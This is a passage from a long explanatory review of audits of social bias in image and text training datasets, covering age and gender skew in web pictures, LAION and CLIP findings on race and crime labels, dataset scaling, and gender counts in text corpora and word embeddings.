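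The pictures show men as older in all five occupational groups, even though women are actually older in sales and service. These reversals are the most convincing part of the comparison, because websites that merely exaggerated real age differences would show women as older in those two groups.

The correlation deserves less weight. Its published interval, 0.11 to 0.15, is about as narrow as 9,000 independent observations would give, which is close to the 8,670 you get by counting 867 occupations once for each gender in each of five years. But the official statistics contain only 50 different numbers (five industries, two genders, five years), so the true uncertainty is much larger.

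The official median for an industry depends mostly on its biggest occupations, while the Google average gives every occupation equal weight. Auctioneers would count for as much as cashiers, although there are far more cashiers. If men in rare jobs are older than men in common ones, this weighting would explain some of the mismatch. The comparison also uses apparent ages for the people in the pictures but actual ages for workers.

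The Census Bureau has better data. It releases anonymous individual records from its American Community Survey, which include age, sex and occupation, and a researcher could use them to build the missing table. Until someone does, the evidence shows that Google's pictures distort broad industries, but not how much they distort the ages of women in any one job.

More than 2,600 of the 3,495 categories have no match in the occupation statistics, and many of these, such as "neighbour", are not jobs. For these, the relevant comparison is with the whole population, where women are older than men on average, so pictures that show women as younger by the same amount are further from reality.

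### How strong the links with status and pay are

Guilbeault and colleagues write in the article's abstract that the age gap is "starkest" for occupations with higher status and earnings. They asked 1,002 Americans to each rate the status and prestige of 20 occupations, then compared the ratings with how likely men were to look older than women in Google's pictures of each occupation. They made the same comparison using an existing measure of prestige, median earnings, and the pay gap between women and men.

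| What they compared with the age gap | Correlation | Share of variation in common |
|---|---|---|
| Status, as rated by the public | 0.08 | 0.6% |
| Prestige, existing measure | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| Median earnings | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| Pay gap between women and men | 0.04 | 0.2% |

All four links are very weak. An occupation's pay barely predicts whether men will look older than women in its pictures. A weak link can still matter when it holds across a whole culture, but it does not support the claim that pictures on the internet show no age gap in junior jobs and a large one in senior jobs.

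Some of the tests also overstate how certain the results are. For public ratings of status, Guilbeault and colleagues report a t-value of 11.28. A t-value measures how far a result is from zero relative to its uncertainty, and the usual threshold for significance is about 2. A correlation of 0.08 across 867 occupations gives a t-value of about 2.4. Reaching 11.28 takes about 20,000 observations, which is the number of individual ratings. For pay, they count each occupation again for every year from 2015 to 2022, although the pictures all date from 2020. If each occupation were counted once, there would still be a link with earnings, but the link with the pay gap would be too weak to distinguish from zero.

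The link with status may also partly reflect the real workforce rather than bias. Many of the best-paid jobs are in management, the only industry where official figures show no sign of women being older. In some of these jobs, senior men may really be older than senior women. Checking this would require age figures for individual occupations.

### Independent evidence from LAION-5B

The best independent check is the LAION-5B audit by Dominguez-Catena and colleagues. They used different tools, and their pictures come from web pages all over the world instead of a search engine's top results. Developers have also trained image generators on LAION-5B. Of the pairings of age, gender and race in the audit's 79,902 faces, age and gender had the strongest association that both tools agreed on.

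In FairFace's labels, women appeared more often than chance would predict below age 30, and men did above it. DeepFace's labels showed the same pattern, but the change from women to men came at age 40, which fits DeepFace's general tendency to give older ages. For women aged 20 to 29, FairFace's labels gave a Ducher's Z of 0.35, where 0 means no association and 1 means the strongest possible.

FairFace labeled about 41% of the faces female. As long as no more than 41% of the faces are in their twenties, a Z of 0.35 means that women are 41 + 0.35 × 59, or about 62%, of the people in that age group. A model that uses these pictures is trained on more men than women overall, but more women than men among people in their twenties.

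Labeling errors alone could produce such a result, for example if the software mistook many older women for men, leaving mostly young women in the "female" group. In a set of 100 women and 100 men, with half of each group under 30, there is no skew. If a tool labels 20% of the older women as men and makes no other mistakes, Z for young women is 0.11. For Z to reach 0.35, the tool would have to mislabel about half of the older women. FairFace has made very few gender errors on generated faces, and although web pictures are harder, an error rate that high is unlikely.

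Errors in age are harder to dismiss. FairFace often picks the wrong age group, and if it placed many women in their thirties in the twenties group, it would create the same kind of skew. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues did not have true ages to test this, and they acknowledge that the two tools may share a bias. But the celebrity collections show a gap in true ages, which such errors can't affect. That makes it unlikely that the gap in the other datasets comes only from errors in estimating age.

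The audit doesn't report the age gap in years, and Z shows only that age and gender are associated within LAION-5B, not that its women are younger than women in the population. But women don't tend to be younger than men in either the US workforce or the US population, so it is only a small step to that second conclusion, at least for American pictures.

### Objections and replies

Women may look younger in pictures because they use more make-up, or because someone has edited the image. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025), a collection of expert reactions, one researcher cites a finding that beauty filters make people look 5.87 years younger on average. That is as large as most of the gaps in the table. But filters also make men look younger, so they create a gap only if people use them more on women. If half of the women's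 pictures had a filter and none of the men's did, the gap would be 2.9 years, which could explain a good part of the Google result.

Make-up could not explain the celebrity results, which rest on dates. Solène Delecourt, one of the Nature article's three authors, gives a different reply in an article by Walsh for UC Berkeley. She says the team found the same pattern in text, which make-up can't affect. That is a weaker answer than the celebrity ages, because a link between words for women and words for youth shows that the association exists in the culture, but not that the women in Google's pictures are younger rather than just younger-looking.

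Whether the women are younger or only look younger makes no difference to what a model learns, though. If filters and make-up make women in its training pictures look six years younger, an image generator will learn to draw younger-looking women.

Photographs of celebrities are poor evidence about nurses or accountants, because the film industry has its own reasons to prefer young women. Guilbeault and colleagues largely accept this. They attribute the age gap among celebrities to hiring bias, status and the objectification of women in entertainment, but reply that these can't explain why the same association between women and youth appears in text from many other sources. The Google and Wikipedia images of ordinary categories answer the objection more directly, but the ages in them are only perceived. The biggest weakness in the evidence is that no collection in the study shows ordinary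 people whose ages are known.

Coders who stereotype women as young may guess their ages too low. The team tested its coders on faces whose true age and gender it knew, and reports that they were accurate and not biased by gender. It also found that the results held after accounting for the coders' own characteristics, which was worth checking because about 43% of the coders were between 18 and 24 and fewer than 3% were over 54. When the researchers simulated coders who misjudged women's ages, the gap remained statistically significant. With so many images, however, even a tiny gap would be significant, so this result is weak evidence of how large the gap would have been.

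The face collections date from 2008 to 2022 and the Google searches from 2020. A study of the web today might find a smaller gap, or a larger one if AI-generated pictures have added to it. This is a fair objection to claims about the current internet, but a weaker one to claims about training data, because the pictures in a dataset don't change after they are collected. Even the 2024 release of LAION-5B, which Dominguez-Catena and colleagues audited, has no newer pictures than the original.

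Experts quoted by Science Media Centre Spain also note that the census data cover only the US. Google searches from six cities showed the same age gap, but the team did not compare the results with the ages of workers in those countries. Where women retire earlier than men or have only recently entered many professions, working women may be younger than working men on average, and the same pictures would be less distorted.

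### Do stereotypes track real differences?

Guilbeault and colleagues set out to address a disagreement, older than web datasets, about whether stereotypes are accurate. The psychologist Lee Jussim and others hold that many common stereotypes accurately describe groups, at least for things people can observe, and would not have spread so widely otherwise. Other research cited in the article treats stereotypes as exaggerated or even illusory. For example, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) argue that people can form false beliefs about groups even when each person learns sensibly from experience.

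The dispute is hard to settle because most stereotypes concern qualities such as intelligence or warmth, which have no agreed measure. Age can be calculated from a date of birth, so a researcher can check whether an association between women and youth is true. This makes the article's result relevant beyond AI.

The result concerns only one association, so it does not refute Jussim in general. Whether the association is accurate depends on the group it is applied to. It is accurate for IMDb, where the actresses were 6.5 years younger in their photographs than the actors. Someone who learned about film stars from IMDb would have a true belief about them. The belief becomes false when that person, or a model, applies it to sales staff, among whom the women are older.

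For age and gender at work, the evidence favors the view that the pictures distort reality. In every year, they show the wrong gender as older in three of the five industries. A defender of Jussim's view could also cite the positive correlation between the pictures and the official ages as a sign that the pictures contain some truth, but at 0.13 that correlation is close to zero.

### Whether these datasets still train and test models

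The word "canonical" fits some of the collections in the Nature article much better than others, and how well it fits depends on the type of model.

Researchers in a narrow field use the face collections to train and test software that recognizes faces or estimates age and gender. Rothe and colleagues trained DEX on IMDb-Wiki, a celebrity collection, and AICIP then used DEX to label UTKFace. In 2026, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues still cited DeepFace's accuracy on IMDb-Wiki as evidence that the tool works. Eidinger and colleagues published Adience with a fixed testing procedure so that others could compare their results. It is reasonable to call these collections "canonical" for this kind of software. Because of the skew, a developer who reports only overall accuracy on IMDb-Wiki is testing mostly on younger women and older men, and could easily miss that a tool fails on women over 60.

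These collections are far too small to have much effect on an image generator or a chatbot. UTKFace and IMDb-Wiki are also licensed only for non-commercial or academic research, so companies are unlikely to have based products on them, though some may have used them anyway. The Google pictures show what the search engine displayed in 2020, and the researchers collected them for a social science study, not as a training dataset.

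The Wikipedia dataset, by contrast, was built to train models on images and text together. Its age gap of 0.71 of a band is the largest of the three that human coders measured. The finding covers only 14,709 faces that matched a category of people, so it may not hold for the rest of the dataset. Still, it is the closest the study comes to showing the skew in material that a modern multimodal model would learn from.

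For image generators, the evidence for the claim comes mainly from LAION-5B, which Guilbeault and colleagues did not examine. Developers trained Stable Diffusion on pictures from it, and others trained open versions of CLIP on the LAION collections. Women clearly appear younger than men in LAION-5B, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the estimate depends on software that nobody has tested for age bias on these pictures.

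Secrecy about training makes it nearly impossible to find out exactly how a commercial chatbot picked up its biases, according to Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*. Calling a dataset "canonical" doesn't show that a particular company trained on it. The company might have used LAION, Wikipedia, licensed photographs or all of them, and each could have a different age gap.

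## What audits of image collections have found about gender, race, place and labels

Auditors have counted other traits besides age in web datasets. In the largest count, Girrbach and colleagues used software to label the gender of 199.9 million people in 107.5 million images from LAION-400M. The software labeled about 42% of them as men, 35% as women, and the rest as "mixed" or "unclear". Men were about 55% of the people labeled as either men or women.

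Only 17% of the images show men and women together, so in most pictures of people, every word of the caption is paired with a single gender. This gives a model many examples from which to learn to associate those words with that gender.

White people are the largest racial group, roughly four times as numerous as Black people, the next largest. The team ran the same software on CC12M, a separate web dataset of 12 million captioned images, and found a similar mix with somewhat more White people. So the composition is probably not unique to LAION, although a fault in the software could make any two collections look alike.

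### Crime words and sentiment in the captions

Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for 63 words related to crime, from "murderer" and "thief" to "malware", "warrant" and "battery". They then compared each group's share of the matching images with its share of the whole dataset.

| Group | Change in share among images with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
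| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

These are relative changes. Men start at about 55%, so a 57% rise takes them to roughly 86% of the people in these images. The share of Middle Eastern people triples, but from a very low base. The share of White people falls by about 12 percentage points, from 56% of the people with a race label to 44%.

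A caption describes a whole picture, so the count can't separate a criminal from a detective, a victim, a lawyer or an actor in a crime drama. Some of the words also have innocent meanings, so "battery" would match an advertisement for a phone battery. Men are the large majority of people arrested and imprisoned in most countries, so even an accurate collection would link them with crime. The figures show that crime words and certain groups appear together more often than the dataset's composition would predict. That matters for a CLIP model, which can't separate the detective from the suspect either, but it is much weaker evidence that websites portray these groups as criminals.

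The race figures have two further problems. First, they exclude everyone without a race label, more than half of the people, and those excluded may differ between the two sets of pictures. For example, if White people in crime pictures are more often masked or far from the camera, their measured share will fall even if just as many are present. Second, the classifier learned each group from pictures whose captions mention particular countries. If many captions about the Middle East accompany war photographs, the classifier may have learned to associate uniforms with Middle Eastern people. Neither problem seems likely to triple a group's share without any real association, but the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

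The team measured sentiment with VADER, a program that uses a list of rated words to score text from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). Among captions that were not neutral, 33% of those for pictures of men were negative, compared with 21% for women. The share was highest for Middle Eastern people, at 40%. The team confirmed the difference between men and women with a trained classifier.

A hate-speech detector gave the opposite ranking, finding more hateful captions for pictures of women. Both results can be true, since a dataset can contain many cheerful captions about women and also more abusive captions about women than about men. But the detector was trained on examples of hate toward women and immigrants, so it was better suited to detecting abuse of women than of men. Many of its high scores were for pornography.

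### Topics linked to each group

To find themes beyond crime, Girrbach and colleagues had a vision-language model describe each person in a sentence or more. A second program then grouped the descriptions into topics, and the team ranked the topics by pointwise mutual information (how far a pairing exceeds chance). These are some of the highest-ranked:

| Group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | basketball, football, assault and injury | gymnastics, poverty and hunger |
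| Middle Eastern | Islam, firearms, military | Islam, data protection, archeology |
| Southeast Asian | Buddhism, martial arts, labor | markets, fruit and vegetables, natural medicine |
| White | ice hockey, aging, management | beauty pageants, pregnancy, flowers |

The paper notes that general topics such as aging and pregnancy rank highly only for White people, and interprets this as a sign that White people are the default in the dataset. That reading is plausible, because pregnancy is no more typical of White women than of other women.

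The table ranks topics by pointwise mutual information, which favors rare but distinctive topics, so it doesn't show what most pictures of each group are about. Kabaddi, a contact sport popular in India, ranks near the top for South Asian men, though few of their pictures may show it. Some entries also look like noise, including data protection for Middle Eastern women and Lamborghini cars for Latina women. Because a model wrote the descriptions, its biases may have affected the result, and Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily separate those biases from what the pictures show.

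### Race and emotion in LAION-5B

In the smaller sample that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues drew from LAION-5B, FairFace and DeepFace both labeled 50 to 60% of the faces White, but they agreed less about other groups. FairFace labeled more faces Middle Eastern and fewer Asian than DeepFace did. DeepFace's count of Black women was lower than expected by chance, while FairFace's was slightly higher. FairFace's count is more believable because DeepFace has often mistaken generated pictures of Black women for men.

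Both tools found a shortage of Middle Eastern women, the only gap between women and men of a particular race that they both found. With FairFace, Ducher's Z for this group was −0.32, which means that women were about 28% of the Middle Eastern faces, compared with about 41% of all faces.

To label emotions, the team used a third classifier, Emo-AffectNet. Men were over-represented among faces labeled angry or disgusted, and women among those labeled happy. The Z of 0.42 for men and anger means men are about 76% of the angry faces, compared with 59% of all faces. For women and happiness, Z was 0.19, which means women are about 52% of the happy faces if no more than 41% of all faces are happy. Links between emotion and race were weaker and often depended on the classifier.

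The emotion classifier Emo-AffectNet is right only 66.4% of the time on a standard test. If its training pictures included few angry women, it may label the same scowl as anger on a man's face but not on a woman's. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues had no human labels to rule this out.

The audit also compared the English and multilingual parts of LAION-5B. The multilingual part had more older people and was slightly more racially diverse, but had a larger majority of men. Its faces were less often happy and more often neutral or sad. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, tested four multilingual versions of CLIP and found no support for the idea that training in many languages reduces bias.

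### Which countries the pictures show

Captions also give a rough idea of place. In LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues counted captions that contain a country's name or adjective:

| Country | Images | Images with a person |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.78 million | 0.42 million |
| France | 1.71 million | 0.47 million |
| United States | 1.67 million | 0.60 million |
| India | 1.59 million | 0.60 million |

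France has about a twentieth of India's population but appears in more captions. Countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia also have few pictures for their size. Some of these mentions have little to do with where a picture was taken. A caption about French windows would count toward France, and American websites have less reason to name their own country than a foreign one. The column for pictures with people is probably the better guide to whose lives the dataset shows, and the United States comes first in that column.

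Earlier benchmarks were also geographically skewed. *No Classification without Representation* (Shankar et al., 2017) traced where the pictures in ImageNet and Open Images, a large Google collection, came from. Of the ImageNet pictures that could be located, about 45% came from the United States and only about 3% from China and India combined. Models trained on these collections did worse on pictures of bridegrooms from countries such as Pakistan and Ethiopia than on pictures of American bridegrooms. Google followed up in 2018 with a competition for models trained on Open Images and tested on pictures from other parts of the world.

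### Offensive labels and withdrawn datasets

A collection can also do harm through its category names. ImageNet and 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of thumbnail-sized web pictures from MIT, both took their categories from WordNet, which includes slurs. Birhane and Prabhu (2021) showed in *Large image datasets* that Tiny Images contained photographs of people labelled with racist and sexist insults. MIT withdrew the collection in 2020, while their paper was still a preprint, and asked researchers to delete their copies. Its makers explained that the pictures were too small and too numerous to check by hand.

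Yang and colleagues (2020), a group that included some of ImageNet's makers, reviewed its categories of people in *Towards fairer datasets*. They objected to insulting categories and to ones that a photograph can't show. Nobody can see from a portrait whether someone is a philanthropist, for example, so whoever labels it has to guess from clothes, age or race. After this review, the makers removed 2,702 categories of people and kept the rest of ImageNet.

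In 2019, Dulhanty and Wong used software to label the age and gender of faces in ImageNet, in an audit that Girrbach and colleagues summarize. Women were about 42% of the faces in the main benchmark but only 31% in the categories of people. Fewer than 2% of the faces in the benchmark looked over 60. Men aged 15 to 29 were the largest group, at 27% of all faces, so nearly half of the men were in that age range.

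In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected links to child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, of which outside experts had confirmed 1,008. LAION took down LAION-5B and LAION-400M in response to this report, rather than to findings of social bias, and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024.

The cleaning was urgent, but it could not have made the dataset more representative, because the suspected links were only about one in every 1.8 million. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues audited the cleaned version and still found skews in age, gender, race and emotion.

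### How a skewed benchmark hides a fault

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit of commercial gender classifiers by Buolamwini and Gebru, also examined the benchmarks that developers were using. It found that about 86% of the people in Adience and about 80% of those in IJB-A, a US government benchmark, had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced test from photographs of members of parliament in Africa and Europe. On that test, the classifiers had high error rates for darker-skinned women, up to 34.7%.

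An invented example shows why the older benchmarks could miss this. Suppose that a benchmark has 1,000 faces, and 100 of them belong to a group that the software handles badly:

| Group | Faces | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 880 | 97.8% |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The developer reports 95%, and readers can't infer the 70% from that number. On a benchmark with 500 faces from each group, the same software would score about 84%.

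The skew also affects what developers choose to fix. Correcting 20 mistakes in the small group would raise its accuracy from 70% to 90%, while correcting all 20 mistakes among everyone else would raise theirs from 97.8% to 100%. Either change would raise overall accuracy by 2 points, so a team that looks only at overall accuracy has no reason to start with the people its software fails most often.

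Reporting results separately for each group solves this only if the benchmark has enough faces from each. An accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 points when measured on 100 faces, and about 20 points on 20 faces. With only 20 faces, the developer could hardly tell a serious fault from chance.

*DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for comparing ways to select training data from the web, provides a real case. Its models mistook 20.7% of Black men, 19.3% of East Asian men and 17% of Southeast Asian men in FairFace for women. The researchers found this because they broke the results down by race and gender together, which FairFace's racial balance made possible. (The models had learned from pictures with blurred faces, which may have contributed to the errors.)

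### Does a larger dataset make bias worse?

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) argued in *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* that making a dataset larger makes its faults worse. They compared LAION-400M with the English part of LAION-5B, which has about 2.3 billion image-text pairs.

They first ran a hate-speech detector on 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger one. It flagged 0.298% of the first set and 0.344% of the second. The samples are large enough to rule out chance as the explanation, but the difference is small, about one extra flagged caption in every 2,000.

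Size may not be the cause of the increase in hateful content, either. LAION kept pairs with a CLIP score of at least 0.30 for the smaller dataset but lowered the cut-off to 0.28 for the larger one. The paper suggests that this looser filter could explain the increase.

The second test used CLIP models trained on each dataset. The researchers gave the models photographs of 597 people from the Chicago Face Database, all with neutral expressions and the same gray T-shirt. For each face, the model chose one of eight captions beginning "a photo of a ...". One option was "human being", four were animals, and the others were "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". In the one model design they tested, the share of Black men labeled "criminal" rose from 14% with the smaller dataset to 77.4% with the larger one.

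The follow-up, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, added smaller models and found the reverse in them. These are the shares of men labeled "criminal":

| Model | Training pairs | Black | Latino | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 (small) | 400 million | 89% | 84% | 63% | 42% |
| ViT-B-16 (small) | 2 billion | 49% | 38% | 27% | 10% |
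| ViT-B-32 (small) | 400 million | 99% | 98% | 89% | 89% |
| ViT-B-32 (small) | 2 billion | 80% | 51% | 33% | 10% |
| ViT-L-14 (large) | 400 million | 12% | 2% | 8% | 0% |
| ViT-L-14 (large) | 2 billion | 77% | 71% | 61% | 29% |

The study covers 14 models, but several are versions of the same model saved at slightly different times, and only three designs were trained on both dataset sizes. Only one of those three was more likely to classify people of color as criminals when trained on the larger dataset. The Mozilla Foundation (2024), where Birhane was a senior adviser, nevertheless announced that larger training datasets have this effect.

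Even within the table, whether bias worsened as the dataset grew depends on the measure. In ViT-B-32, fewer men of every race were labeled criminals after the dataset grew, but the gap between Black and White men widened from 10 points to 46. In the large model, that gap grew from 4 points to 16, but the ratio between the two groups fell from about 1.5 to 1.3. Readers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on whether they care more about how often the label is applied or who receives it.

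The rise in the large model is also less clear, because for Black men one insulting label mostly replaced another. "Criminal" rose by 63 percentage points, "suspicious person" fell by 65, and "human being" hardly changed. The clearest deterioration was among women. The share labeled "human being" fell by 15 points for Black women, 41 for Latina women and 56 for White women.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that someone could easily reverse the results by choosing other labels or models. An earlier test of CLIP by Agarwal and colleagues (2021) supports this, since adding "child" to the options greatly reduced how often the model gave young people insulting labels. The 2024 paper also notes that the number of training passes and the batch size may have influenced the results. Judging by the file names, the large model trained on 2 billion pairs processed about 32 billion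 examples and its counterpart about 13 billion. So the comparison changes the dataset's size, its filter and the amount of training at once.

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, ran a separate test with other faces and captions. They measured the largest relative gap between groups, so if a model labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminal, the score is 0.5. In their table, models trained on the larger dataset scored worse in 14 of 24 comparisons and better in 10, which is about what chance would produce. This contradicts their statement that every measure got worse with the larger dataset.

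One pattern in that table does agree with the earlier work. In the large model, the racial gap in crime labels grew on both sets of faces, from 2.76 to 4.02 on one and from 2.18 to 4.64 on the other. But the share of faces with a crime label stayed at 3% on the first set and fell from 8% to 7% on the second, whereas it jumped in the Chicago photographs. When so few faces receive a label, a handful of pictures can greatly change the relative gap.

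Other studies have had mixed results. Berg and colleagues (2022) found less gender bias in CLIP models trained on larger datasets, but they compared only nine models. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, found that the more data a CLIP model was trained on, the more closely its ratings of faces matched people's first impressions. This suggests that models learn subtle prejudices more readily from larger datasets, though crude prejudices don't necessarily get worse.

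Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, which tested 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They measured how much more closely each model associated one group than another with pleasant words and pictures. The choice of dataset predicted the results better than anything else they examined, and the model's design made little difference.

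LAION's racial skew persisted when the dataset grew to 2 billion pairs, and one widely used large model did worse on several measures. These findings don't support a general rule that bias grows with dataset size. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train models on random subsets of a single dataset, with the same filter and number of training steps, and repeat each run several times.

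## Auditing text collections

Auditors examine a corpus (a large collection of text) by counting words, since it has no faces to label. This avoids the mistakes of face classifiers but introduces others, because a word can have several meanings and may not refer to the person an auditor has in mind.

### What auditors count

| Count | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Pronouns, such as "she" and "he" | People who write as "I", and uses of "he" for someone of unknown gender |
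| Gendered words and names, such as "mother" or "Emma" | Other meanings ("miss", "pop") and names that change gender between countries, such as Andrea |
| Gendered words near an occupation | Whether the word refers to the worker |
| The website or country a page comes from | Who wrote the page |

Pronouns are the easiest terms to count, but many matches are irrelevant. *MISGENDERED* (2023) looked up pronouns in C4, a cleaned English extract of Common Crawl. One of the top results for "she" was an advertisement for wall art with a slogan, and a search for "co", a rare gender-neutral pronoun, found a sign company in Colorado. Pronoun counts can also miss relevant text written in the first person. Gadhia and colleagues had OLMo 3 write 9,600 stories about workers whose gender the prompt stated, and 15.9% of the stories were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns. A pronoun count would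 also miss many personal blogs.

Counting gendered words near an occupation produces errors when a sentence mentions two people. In "The surgeon thanked the nurse for her help", a same-sentence count links "her" to both the surgeon and the nurse. In their audit of OLMo 3's instruction examples, Gadhia and colleagues instead used a language classifier to label the worker's gender in each passage. This handles such sentences better, but the result depends on the classifier, as it does in an audit of faces.

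### Gender counts in English corpora

*ROBBIE* (2023), a comparison of bias tests for language models, gives the share of documents in four corpora that contain at least one female or male pronoun:

| Corpus | Documents | With a female pronoun | With a male pronoun | Male-to-female ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 642 million | 26.6% | 47.9% | 1.8 |
| OpenWebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 16.6 million | 23.6% | 52.5% | 2.2 |
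| English Wikipedia | 5.9 million | 14.4% | 39.5% | 2.7 |
| HackerNews (a technology forum) | 0.8 million | 7.2% | 27.3% | 3.8 |

These figures can understate the imbalance, because a document with one "her" and fifty uses of "he" counts once in each column. Research cited in *How far can bias go?* found that fewer than 18% of Wikipedia biographies are about women, so there are more than four about men for each one about a woman. The ratio for pronouns is only 2.7, probably in part because articles about men also mention their mothers and wives.

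Percentages that look comparable can also have different bases. *BeanCounter* (2024), a corpus of business filings, reports female pronouns in 29.8% of the filings that contain any third-person pronoun for people, including "they". Those filings make up 68.2% of the corpus, so female pronouns appear in about 20% of all filings. That is lower than the share in Common Crawl, although 29.8% looks higher.

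*MISGENDERED* found that male pronouns appear in more documents than female pronouns do in C4 and the Pile, a mix of web pages, books, code and research papers. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) found that 66.1% of the distinct words in the Pile appear near "he" at least once, while 43.9% appear near "she" at least once.

That gap exaggerates the difference in how writers describe women and men. "He" is more common than "she", so it has more chances to appear near any unusual word. According to the paper, the Pile also still contains some Spanish text, in which "he" means "I have". Pointwise mutual information corrects for how common each word is. On that measure, the typical word leans only slightly toward "he" (a median difference of −0.13, where 0 is balance).

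In Dolma, *How far can bias go?* found that only 28 of 220 occupations appear more often with female words than with male ones. The most female was "homemaker", at 84.8%. The paper scores each occupation by how far its female share is from 50%, then averages the scores within each sector:

| Sector | Average distance from an even split |
|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 0.37 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.32 |
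| Management | 0.30 |
| Cleaning | 0.02 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 |

If all the jobs in the sector lean male, a distance of 0.37 means that women account for about 13% of the gendered words. The low scores at the bottom reflect nearly even splits, which do not match the workforce. Women hold most healthcare support jobs in the US, so an even split there under-represents them. Women are under-represented in Dolma overall compared with the US workforce, and much of this pattern reappears in the OLMo model trained on it.

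### Where the text comes from

The English version of C4 leans heavily toward Wikipedia, patents and US news, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Its multilingual version, mC4, has 2.7 trillion tokens of English but only 600,000 of Javanese, a language with tens of millions of speakers. Filters can skew a corpus further if they remove more text by or about some groups than others.

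Recent audits have looked more at place and language than at gender. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) used web addresses to assign a region to pages in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two newer corpora drawn from Common Crawl. It found some text for every region on every cultural topic it checked, but some regions had more than 100 times as much as others. A web address can suggest a country but doesn't show the author's gender or age.

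*Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) had an AI agent write tests that find faulty pages in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, including pages in another language. The agent never labels pages itself, so other people can rerun its tests and get the same result. The audit doesn't measure social bias, but an auditor needs to find faulty pages before measuring it, because text in the wrong language can distort a gender count, as with the Spanish "he" in the Pile.

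### Languages with grammatical gender

An English word list can't simply be translated into Spanish, because every Spanish noun has a grammatical gender, even nouns for objects such as tables and chairs. Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias*, used a chatbot to find each noun and pronoun in a sentence, decide whether it refers to a person, and record its grammatical gender. They then counted only the words for people.

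In four widely used Spanish datasets, the ratio of masculine to feminine words ranged from 4:1 to 6:1. In English translations of the same text, the ratio ranged from 1:1 to 3.5:1. The people in the text are the same, so the difference comes from grammar and from what each method counts. Spanish traditionally uses the masculine plural for mixed groups, so "doctores" can mean male doctors or doctors in general.

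Derner and colleagues count all masculine plurals as male, even those that may refer to mixed groups. They argue that using the masculine for both genders is a form of under-representation because writers can name both. Their choice is reasonable for studying a model's training text, but it means that a ratio of 6 to 1 does not show that the text mentions six men for every woman. The method can also overcount women, since "persona" (person) is feminine even when it refers to a man. French, German and Dutch also have masculine forms that can refer to mixed groups, as *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) explains, so gender ratios from different languages are hard to compare.

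Researchers who can't see a model's training text sometimes use other data as a substitute for it. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compared model output for four countries with counts of film and television characters, including a set of films in which 15.7% of doctors were women. The output leaned toward men about as much as the films did. But nobody knows how much writing about those films was in the training text, so the match is weak evidence of what that text contained.

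### Word embeddings and the association test

Two words can have similar uses without ever appearing together. "Kettle" and "teapot" may rarely share a sentence, but both appear near "tea" and "boiled". Word embeddings capture this similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers, often 300, that software assigns to a word so that words with similar surroundings get similar lists.

Each list can be treated as an arrow, and cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction:

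cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Both arrows have a length of 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Arrows pointing in the same direction score 1, and those in unrelated directions score about 0. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* (Bailey, Williams and Cimpian, 2022) reports that the similarity of "scientist" is 0.77 with "researcher", 0.20 with "smart" and 0.04 with "instead".

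In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan turned this measure into a test for bias, the Word Embedding Association Test. They modeled it on a psychological test that times how quickly people pair words. For each word, the researcher calculates its average similarity to a list of male words and subtracts its average similarity to a list of female words. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Word | Similarity to male words | Similarity to female words | Difference |
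|---|---|---|---|
| physics | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| chemistry | 0.28 | 0.22 | +0.06 |
| poetry | 0.22 | 0.28 | −0.06 |
| dance | 0.18 | 0.28 | −0.10 |

The average difference is +0.08 for the sciences and −0.08 for the arts, a gap of 0.16. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the four differences (0.095) gives an effect size of about 1.7. To test whether chance could produce this gap, the researcher regroups the words in every possible way. The four words can be split into a science pair and an arts pair in six ways, and only one gives a gap this large in this direction. Chance would therefore produce such a result one time in six, despite the large effect size, so real tests use longer lists. For science and the arts, Caliskan and colleagues found an effect size of 1.24.

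The test can't show whether a gap comes from associations with men, with women, or with both. If all four words had a similarity of 0.25 to male words, while the sciences had 0.17 and the arts 0.33 to female words, the gap would still be 0.16, but the stereotype would concern only women. Bailey and colleagues found roughly this pattern in Common Crawl. Words for women were closer to traits stereotyped as feminine, such as "compassionate", than to masculine ones, such as "brave", but words for men were about equally close to both.

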